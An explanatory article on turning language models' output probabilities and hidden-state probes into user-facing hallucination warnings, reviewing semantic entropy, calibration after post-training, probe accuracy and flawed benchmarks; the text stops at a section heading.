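# Showing users a language model's internal uncertainty: hallucination flags in real products

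## What an internal uncertainty signal is, and the case for showing it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, search engines and office software now rely on these models. Much of what the models write is correct, but some of it is *hallucination*, which means statements that are plausible but false, or that the model's source material does not support. Hallucinations look like the rest of the text. However, while producing each word, the model computes numbers that carry some information about whether the word is wrong. A product could use those numbers to show a warning, such as a coloured word or an underlined phrase.

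Recent tests show why readers might want an uncertainty signal. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were subtler, such as giving an outdated figure as current or presenting a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. For instance, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all mistook a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one. That trial used claims the charity was already checking, so the count can't be used to estimate how often chatbots get everyday questions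 wrong. OpenAI and Google also objected that tests through a developer interface do not reproduce what ordinary users see.

Error rates depend heavily on the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week audit in February 2026 in which the best three of six chatbots correctly answered more than 93% of multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, although the average for questions from the Hindi service was 79.3%. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (2026) reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, counting wrong dates, numbers and attributions. A paragraph has more details to get wrong than a multiple-choice reply. Someone who gets good answers nine times in ten has little reason to check for the bad one, and no way of knowing which it is. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public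 services* cites a finding that people follow bad advice from automated systems partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors".

### How a model produces text

A model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then adds either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Suppose an answer has reached the words "the phone was a". The model might give "Samsung" a probability of 0.35 and "Black", the start of "BlackBerry", 0.30, with the rest spread over other continuations (the numbers are invented). If it draws "Black", the sentence continues about a BlackBerry as smoothly as it would have about a Samsung, and the reader does not see the alternatives.

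Developers usually handle a model's *output probabilities* as *log-probabilities*, or logprobs. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it produced. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to a logprob of about −1.20, and a probability near 1 corresponds to a logprob just below 0.

An internal uncertainty signal is any score computed from a language model's output probabilities or its hidden states. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state* in that layer. The model then converts the last layer's hidden state into the output probabilities. Hidden states may hold information that the probabilities don't show in a usable form. Researchers extract it by training a *probe*, a small classifier that learns which patterns in the hidden states go with error.

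### A legal answer with invented details

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's answer about the American court case Riley v. California with the suspect words highlighted. The facts of the case are easy to look up. In August 2009, according to the Federalist Society, police stopped David Riley's car over expired registration tags, found two guns while inventorying its contents, and arrested him. His phone was a Samsung Instinct (Michael Doyle, *In legal matters, are smartphones too chatty for your own good?*). In 2014 the Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they have arrested (SCOTUSblog, *Riley v. California*).

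The model's answer mentions a "BlackBerry Curve 8330", a person called "Jonathan M. Madero", and something happening "at his residence in San Diego". The last phrase is invented, but the wording doesn't reveal this, because Riley did belong to a San Diego gang and police do arrest people at home. A probe still detected it, although Obeso and colleagues had built the probe mainly to find made-up names, dates and citations. The probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1, and the picture shows higher scores in deeper yellow. The researchers' prompts made invention more likely by asking for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible.

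### What an internal signal is not

An internal uncertainty signal is different from the confidence a model expresses in words. A model generates phrases such as "I am fairly sure" or "80% confident" token by token, like any other text, and training can change them while the answer stays wrong. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, named the wrong referee for a match without hedging. A version with small add-ons that the researchers had trained to improve detection also gave a wrong name, but then added that it could not confirm it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) treats such self-reports as one family of uncertainty measures, alongside scores from token probabilities and from the agreement between several answers to the same question. Agreement between answers is closely related to the internal signal because each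 answer is a new sample from the model's output probabilities.

An outside check compares the answer with something other than the model. A typical system splits the text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and judges whether the evidence supports it. A search about Riley's phone would turn up the Samsung. An internal signal can only mark the word "BlackBerry" as doubtful, without supplying the right phone or a reason why the BlackBerry is wrong. But it takes less work to produce. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches. A probe instead uses numbers the model has already computed. Outside checks also make mistakes. The researchers tested their own checker, a language model with web search, on reworded Wikipedia passages in which they had planted errors. It missed about a fifth of the errors and marked about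 16% of the untouched details as unsupported.

The standing notice under a chat window that the model can make mistakes differs from an internal uncertainty signal because it is the same under every answer, so it cannot help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that the major platforms all carry such warnings and that users often accept incorrect answers anyway.

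### Unsure but right, sure but wrong

Even a perfect measure of a model's uncertainty would not measure error. In an answer that begins "the police stopped his", the words "car" and "vehicle" may split the probability almost evenly, so whichever one the model produces will have a mediocre logprob, though the sentence will be true either way. A model can also divide the probability among three dates and still produce the correct one.

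It is worse for the user when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. Suppose the government changed a benefit rate last month, and the model learned the old rate from thousands of web pages. It may then put nearly all its probability on the old figure. Full Fact did not measure the chatbots' probabilities, but the outdated facts it found would probably have a high probability and therefore no warning.

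A flag based on uncertainty alone would mark a harmless choice between "car" and "vehicle" but miss an outdated benefit rate that the model states with confidence. A probe is more likely to handle both correctly, because researchers train it on examples of error rather than uncertainty. But it still relies on the model's hidden states, which won't reflect last month's change in the law unless that change appeared in the model's training data or input.

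### From signal to screen

Four steps lead from the model's numbers to a warning: measuring, scoring, setting a threshold and displaying.

Measuring means recording the logprob or the hidden state of each token as the model writes. Scoring turns these records into one number for each word or phrase, and there is more than one way to do it. Villavicencio and colleagues discard punctuation, average the logprobs of the tokens that make up a word, and compute

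uncertainty = 1 − exp(average logprob).

For a word of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average logprob is −0.34 and the uncertainty is 0.29. Obeso and colleagues instead give a phrase the highest score of any token in it, because a mistake is often in one place. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and averaging can hide that token's high score. With the maximum, though, a long phrase is more likely to get a high score by accident.

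The next choice is the threshold, the score above which a warning appears. In the Riley picture it is 0.4. The same paper uses 0.25 for a medical answer and 0.30 for a mathematical one, so a token scoring 0.35 would be flagged in those two pictures but not in the one about Riley. These thresholds were chosen for printed illustrations, but every product has to set one too or let its users set it. Villavicencio and colleagues let people in their study move the threshold themselves. Their display shaded uncertain words in red and showed the exact value when the reader pointed at a word.

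### Counting right and wrong flags

A *flag* is a warning raised when a score passes the threshold. The usual measures of how well flags work come from one table of counts. For example, the table might cover 1,000 statements, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct statements | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

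*Recall* is the share of errors that get a flag, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The *false positive rate* is the share of correct statements that get a flag, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flags that fall on errors, here 70 out of 160, or about 44%. More than half of this imaginary product's warnings would be unfounded, even though it flags only one correct statement in ten. A standing disclaimer amounts to a flag on every statement, so its recall and false positive rate are both 100%, and its precision is 10%, the share of all statements that are wrong.

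The 1,000 statements are hypothetical, but the two rates are realistic. Obeso and colleagues report recall of about 70% at a false positive rate of 10% for their best probes on long answers, which they judge not good enough for production use.

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct statements. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table allows a rough estimate if we pair a random error with a random correct statement. Only the error is flagged in 63% of pairs (0.7 × 0.9), and only the correct statement is flagged in 3%. The other 34% are ties, with both statements flagged or neither, and each tie counts as half a success. This gives an AUC of 0.63 + 0.17, or 0.80. The full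 scores could give a higher or lower AUC because they also rank the two statements in each tied pair.

Asking a model whether it has hallucinated works better on short answers than on long ones. Obeso and colleagues had two Llama models write answers, then asked them whether a particular sentence contained a hallucination. Their replies reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, where readers most need to know which part is wrong. The larger model did clearly better than the smaller one, and both date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

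### The argument in five premises

The case for showing flags to users depends on all of the following claims. Evidence for one may not support the others, since a signal may closely track errors in the laboratory and still not help readers.

1. The internal signal tracks error. Wrong statements must tend to score higher than correct ones. This fails if the two score about alike, as they would if most errors were of the sure-but-wrong kind.
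2. The score keeps its meaning on the product's own traffic. If eight in ten statements with a certain score were wrong in testing, about eight in ten should be wrong among the questions that customers ask (*calibration* is the name for this agreement between score and error rate). A detector built on trivia that gives the same score to sound and unsound legal advice would refute it.
3. Enough flags are right to deserve attention. The premise is false if any threshold low enough to catch a useful share of errors also produces so many false alarms that people stop looking.
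4. People who see the flags decide better. They have to reject more of the wrong statements without throwing out too many of the right ones. If they go on accepting wrong answers as before (*overreliance*), or take the absence of a flag as proof that a statement is true, then even accurate flags do no good.
5. The developer can obtain the signal in time. Many products run on another company's model, and that company may release neither hidden states nor probabilities. A score that arrives after the user has copied the answer into a court filing is also too late.

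## Signals from the model's output probabilities

The output probabilities are the obvious place to look for a signal that tracks error, because the model has to compute them anyway to choose each token. They start out as *logits*, raw scores that can be any number, one for every token in the vocabulary. A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary.

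Suppose a model is asked which phone David Riley was carrying, and its answer can begin only with the tokens "Black", "Samsung" or "Nokia", which have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 0.67 is the probability that the model writes "Black" next, not the probability that Riley was carrying a BlackBerry.

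Developers can also divide the logits by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Black" from 0.67 to 0.87. Low temperatures make repeated answers more alike, which affects methods that compare them.

### Three scores for one answer

Say the model answers "BlackBerry Curve" in three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token produced | Probability | Logprob | Other candidates | Entropy |
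|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | −0.41 | Samsung 0.24, Nokia 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Berry | 0.99 | −0.01 | one other token, 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Curve | 0.60 | −0.51 | Bold 0.40 | 0.67 |

The *mean log-probability* is the sum of the logprobs divided by the number of tokens, here −0.93 ÷ 3, or −0.31. *Perplexity* is exp(−mean log-probability), here 1.36. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token it produced a probability of 1, and a model choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step would have a perplexity of 2. The two scores contain the same information, so they rank answers identically.

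*Token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step:

entropy = −Σ p × log p, summed over all candidate tokens.

The three entropies in the table average 0.52 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. Unlike a logprob, entropy doesn't depend on which token the model samples. If it had sampled "Nokia", the first logprob would have dropped to −2.41, but the entropy of that step would still be 0.83.

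Averaging over tokens corrects for length. Each added token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1, so without the correction every long answer would look doubtful. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also use the average in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

Even these simple scores carry some information about error. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested five models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. Length-normalised probability achieved an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76 and outperformed their probes. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested three families of open models on six benchmarks. Higher-probability answers were usually more likely to be correct when compared across questions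 in the same benchmark. This link was strongest in mathematics and weaker in medicine, science and general knowledge. It also tended to be weaker where the model was less accurate, which is where users most need a warning.

### Doubt about the wording

A token may have a low probability only because another word would do as well, as with "car" and "vehicle". The same can happen with whole answers, when a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The scores above can't distinguish this from real doubt between Paris and Lyon, because they are computed from token probabilities without regard to meaning.

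*Semantic entropy* deals with this by measuring disagreement between meanings. Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 paper had proposed it the year before, and the later paper, published in *Nature*, brought it into wide use. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, made this judgement.
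3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale them so that the groups total 1, and compute the entropy over groups instead of tokens.

A simpler version replaces the probabilities in step 3 with counts, so it works even when a provider returns only text. The researchers found that it performs about as well. Suppose six of ten answers say BlackBerry, three say Samsung and one says Nokia. The semantic entropy is

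−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten answers that agree give 0, however differently they are worded. Ten that all disagree give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30.

In this example the right answer, Samsung, is in the minority. The 0.90 applies to the question, so it would be the same whichever phone the product showed the user. The probabilities of the individual answers don't help much in choosing between them either. When Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to the same question, the more probable ones were no more likely to be right on average, except in mathematics.

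Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgement. One model answered that BSkyB's digital service launched "in 1998" in some samples and "on 1 October 1998" in others. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method counted these as different meanings and wrongly signalled doubt. Samples can also disagree because a question has several correct answers. The number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction, for example, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers to one test question.

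### How well semantic entropy finds errors

The 2024 test used six open models and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The models answered in one sentence without seeing any source text, because they made too few errors to study when they had it. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached an AUC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.70. The two entropy measures differ only in the grouping, so a good part of the apparent doubt in token probabilities must have been about wording.

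Longer text is harder to check for agreement because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the agreement among new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The method did less well in a later, harder test on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, where Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.71 for their adaptation of semantic entropy, well below that of their probes.

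The results on newer models are worse still. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven small datasets, several of them about finance. On GPT-5.4, the newest model, standard semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to guessing. This is because the model often gave the same wrong answer ten times, or at least ten answers that fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy 0 by definition. Depending on the dataset, this happened for 39% to 99% of the questions it got wrong.

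Some of this failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*) and grouped answers with similar embeddings, rather than checking whether the answers implied each other. Two readings of a cheque that differ by one digit can easily end up in the same group. On handwritten cheques, the grouped score had an AUC of 0.50, but a graded measure of similarity computed from the same answers reached 0.77, so the answers did differ and the grouping hid it. Better grouping would not fix the method everywhere, because the graded measure reached only 0.54 on questions about finance and law.

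Token probabilities helped in part. One score combined the average token entropy of the ten answers with the variation in their mean log-probabilities, and it ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. The service returned only one candidate per token for that model, which makes the entropy part zero, so the score depended entirely on the variation between answers. However, when all the answers fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the wrong ones still looked more certain than a typical correct one.

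### Errors that the model repeats

The main objection to all of these scores is that a model looks certain when it makes the same mistake every time. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such mistakes "stubborn hallucinations" and argues that any method based on disagreement must miss them, because the wrong answers agree with each other. An outdated benefit rate is a likely example, since ten samples would all give the old figure.

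The method's inventors claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another random draw could have produced a different answer. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The inventors do not claim to detect misconceptions learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Sebastian Farquhar said in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024).

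The dispute is therefore about how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argued that arbitrary errors were a main category because their score predicted errors of all kinds better than methods that could, in principle, also detect consistent ones. That was a reasonable inference for 2023 models answering from memory. The shares Pawar and colleagues report suggest it no longer holds for some current models and tasks, even allowing for their loose grouping.

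Some of the published success may also come from cases where the user needs no help. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that a reply such as "I don't know" is not a hallucination, although only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as a confident error. It re-evaluates 14 detection methods on two models, separating these admissions from confident errors. The methods mostly gave the admissions higher scores, so a detector can get a good AUC by flagging answers in which the model has already said it is unsure. Among the confident errors, scores based on meaning worked better on those that the model corrects when the question is reworded than on those that survive every rewording.

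### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers train a *base model* to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then *post-train* it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's probabilities were highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the post-trained version's were much less so.

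More recent open models follow the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the answer options into ten bins by the model's probability, then averaged the gap between mean probability and accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. This *expected calibration error* rose from about 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the post-trained models in chat format. The increase varied a lot between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the small Gemma 3 4B. Post-training caused most of the increase, and the chat format added a little. Accuracy improved in all six models.

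*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a partly proved, partly conjectured explanation for why base models are often better calibrated than post-trained ones. Suppose a base model gives its top answers 70% probability, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text, so training on prediction tends to remove the mismatch. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers does not create this pressure. In more than 650 evaluations, with 50 sampled answers per question, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated over meanings as well as tokens, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but further training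 on pairs of better and worse answers made the model significantly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

Premise 1 can still hold despite this damage, because it only requires wrong answers to score as more uncertain than right ones, whatever the exact scores. If a model gave all its wrong answers a probability of 0.97 and all its right ones 0.99, its AUC would be perfect even though it would be badly overconfident. Zenn and Geiping found that probability and correctness were still mostly correlated in post-trained models, and more consistently than in base models. Post-training threatens premise 2 more, because a displayed "97% certain" would mislead users.

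*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a small base model as a reference to calibrate a post-trained one, and cut GPT-4o's calibration error from about 21% to 7%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the training. It rewards correct answers, and adds a reward when a correct answer agrees with the model's other answers to the same question or an incorrect answer disagrees with them. If this works, the model should repeat the same error across its answers less often, which would address the main weakness of semantic entropy.

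### After long reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which improves the answers but makes the remaining errors harder to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities of the final answer token in multiple-choice tests with and without reasoning. For a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reasoning raised accuracy on the 57-subject test from 55% to 77%, but the entropy of the answer fell by almost 90% and the AUC dropped from 0.72 to 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B the AUC dropped from 0.80 to 0.76, so the probabilities remained informative for both models, but less than without reasoning.

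A likely cause is that the model has already chosen its answer by the time it writes it out. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens come after the model first reaches its final answer. If the reasoning has already concluded "BlackBerry" and repeated it twice, the final "BlackBerry" is close to copying, and its high probability is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Any hesitation would appear earlier in the text.

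Comparing several complete runs of reasoning is one way to recover the lost uncertainty signal, and Cheng and colleagues found that methods based on consistency degraded less than those based on the model's internal states. But disagreement between runs can also misstate the risk of error. When base models reasoned through grade-school arithmetic, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common answer was almost always right even when it had only a weak lead, so the disagreement overstated the risk. On competition mathematics, post-trained models that reasoned were overconfident instead. Cheng and colleagues tested open models, most of them small, so how much of the signal is lost in large commercial models that reason at length out of the user's sight remains unknown.

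## Signals from the model's hidden states

Output probabilities give little warning of a mistake that a model repeats in every answer. A probe might do better, because researchers train it on examples of errors and it does not rely on uncertainty in the model's output. Probes have produced the best published results on long answers. Researchers dispute how much of that success comes from the hidden states, and how much from easy tests or from information already in the text and the probabilities.

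### How a probe computes a score

The simplest kind is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had produced weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0 and a constant of −1.5. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives 2.1. Adding the constant gives 0.6, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.65. A real hidden state in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer has 8,192 weights and a constant, compared with the model's 70 billion weights. Obeso and colleagues place their probe 95% of the way through the layers.

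Researchers find the weights using text in which each token is labeled 1 if it belongs to a hallucination and 0 if not. The penalty for a score p is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. A score of 0.65 therefore gets a penalty of 0.43 on a hallucinated token and 1.05 on one that isn't. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty over thousands of answers.

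Names and dates cause a difficulty, because the label covers the whole phrase. In the Riley answer's "BlackBerry Curve 8330", the token "Berry" is a perfectly ordinary continuation of "Black", and a probe that had to give it a high score would be learning the wrong lesson. Obeso and colleagues therefore mix two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × penalty on every token + ω × penalty on the highest score in each detail.

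ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, every token counts, which gives the probe plenty to learn from. By the end, only the highest score in each name, date or number matters, so a wrong detail needs just one high-scoring token, while every token in a correct detail has to score low. The finished probe also scores a phrase by its highest-scoring token.

### Labels from a model with web search

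Obeso and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify false details in thousands of long answers. They assembled more than 20,000 prompts on general topics, famous people, research literature and landmark American court cases, and had the models answer a sample of them. They chose landmark cases because the models mostly refused to answer questions about less famous ones. Claude then picked out the names, dates, quantities and citations in the answers, searched the web for each, and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. They discarded any label whose text did not appear word for word in the answer, because Claude occasionally corrected claims that the answer did not contain.

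The labels are noisy. A person who checked the labels on 50 details agreed with 84% of them. In the test on reworded Wikipedia passages, the labelling model found 729 of 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details. At these rates, if 300 of 1,000 details were false, the model would mark about 242 of the false details and 111 of the true ones, so nearly a third of its hallucination labels would be wrong. Using the stronger Claude Opus 4 for the test labels raised the measured AUC by only about 0.01, which is somewhat reassuring, although two models from the same family may well make the same mistakes.

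Noise in the test labels usually makes a probe look worse than it is, because a correct prediction is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong. But the labels may also be biased in the probe's favour. The labelling model was instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims, and anything it could not verify counted as a hallucination, so a probe could score well partly by recognising obscure claims.

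### How well the probes did

The researchers trained probes for their two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. The table below shows the results for the 70B model. Each cell gives the AUC, then the recall when the threshold flags 10% of correct details.

| Method | Long answers, general | Long answers, medical | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
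|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) | 0.78 (43%) |
| Token entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) | 0.69 (32%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.79 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.86 (69%) |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.88 (65%) |

On long answers, the linear probe caught about twice as many false details as perplexity or token entropy at the same rate of false alarms. It did just as well on the medical questions from a benchmark it had not trained on, although its training prompts did include medical topics. More surprisingly, the probe's highest token score in a mathematics solution separated right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, even though the training data contained no worked solutions. A wrong solution needn't contain an invented name or date,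 so the probe must have learned something broader than how to spot them.

The trivia figures are inflated because Obeso and colleagues removed the borderline cases. They asked the model each question five times and kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time. Even on these questions, the linear probe did not always score highest. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.92, while plain token entropy reached 0.94.

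The researchers repeated the long-answer test on three other open models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, with only 2,000 labelled answers for each. Linear probes reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the general questions. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a fairly small training set.

### Training the model along with the probe

The last row of the table comes from a variant that also changes the model. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Obeso and colleagues train these matrices together with the probe, so that the layers below it produce hidden states that make errors easier to detect. This raises the AUC on long answers by 0.03 to 0.04.

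The additions also affect what the model writes. Unrestricted LoRA training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a 57-subject exam from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judging model rated its answers above the original's only 36% of the time. The setting used for most of the published LoRA results scored 67.4% on the exam and 34% in the answer comparison. A product team is unlikely to accept these losses in exchange for better warnings.

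However, the researchers avoided most of the damage by adding a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the altered model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. With the penalty at a suitable strength, the altered 8B model scored 71.2% on the exam, the judge preferred it slightly more often than not, and the AUC stayed at 0.89. A linear probe carries no such risk because it reads the hidden states without changing the text.

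### Moving a probe to other text and other models

Trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, so a developer would like to train a probe on trivia and use it everywhere. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long ones, however many examples they had. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. Most earlier research on probes used short questions, so we can't infer much from it about how the same probes would do on a page of legal advice.

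Probes transferred more easily between models. Obeso and colleagues ran text written by one model through another and applied a probe to the second model's hidden states. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored text written by its own model. This makes observer models possible. The researchers take this result as a sign that probes capture features of factuality that different models share.

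This result also complicates the idea that a probe detects the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. A second model has no access to that uncertainty, so its probe must rely on the wording of the text or on the second model's knowledge of the subject. Knowledge does seem to matter, since probes on larger models did better, and every probe did better on text by smaller models than on text by larger ones. The paper suggests that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, and the smaller model's probe then flags them as hallucinations.

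These comparisons all use AUC, so they would not detect a uniform rise in scores on new material. Such a rise would make a fixed threshold flag far more text.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Obeso and colleagues tested how a probe would affect a working system. They gave five models SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, and monitored the probe's score on each token. As soon as a score exceeded the threshold, the system stopped writing and gave an "I don't know" response.

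Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76 of every 100 questions and got 28% of those right, or 21 right answers and 55 wrong ones. With the probe at a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19 and got half of them right, or about 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The probe removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. The other four models lost 46% to 71% of their right answers at the same threshold. Obeso and colleagues cite this trade-off as another reason for calling the probes too unreliable for production.

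A flag would be gentler than a refusal, because the user would still see the answers that were right. Flagging instead of refusing in the same experiment would have put warnings on roughly 57 of every 100 answers, and about 45 of those 57 would have been wrong. Four out of five is a good hit rate for a warning, but it depends on a test in which the model was usually wrong.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

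Some published results for probes are implausibly good. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six question-and-answer datasets used to test hallucination detectors. In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording, without any information about the model's uncertainty.

To measure the problem, they built a baseline that compares only the words of the two answers, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most popular datasets. Their own probe, which tracks how the hidden states change between four upper layers, scored 0.96. When they had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, the probe's AUC fell to 0.62. An AUC near 1 on HaluEval is therefore no evidence for premise 1.

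Hussain and Kantarcioglu then compared 22 detection methods on two collections without this flaw. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, their probe and SAPLMA, a simpler probe from 2023, both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. Most methods that learn without labelled errors scored below 0.70. On RAGTruth, where human experts marked statements that the retrieved documents did not support, the same two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

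The paper's text and results disagree in two places. According to the text, the wording baseline scored at about chance on both of the sounder collections, but the results list a score of 0.77 for it on HaluBench. If 0.77 is correct, the best probes still beat this baseline, which has no access to the model, but only by 0.14, a much smaller lead than the text implies. The text also states that no method exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results list 0.78 for a method that measures how much the hidden states vary between ten answers.

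The set-up may also partly explain the failure on RAGTruth. The probes were trained on only 400 labelled answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu averaged the hidden states over the whole response for their own probe, which could easily dilute the signal from one unsupported phrase. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had more success by labelling individual phrases in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* Their probes reliably found errors on three tasks in which a model works from a source, and came within 5% of their best performance as early as the fourth layer. But the probes did poorly on tasks they weren't trained for, and those trained on errors planted by people did poorly on errors that models make naturally. A company that wants to flag unsupported statements in its document summaries should therefore expect to label its own summaries as training data.

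The HaluEval flaw does not apply to Obeso and colleagues' main experiment, because the models wrote their own answers and the prompts contained no reference answer to copy or compare with.

### When the probabilities do as well

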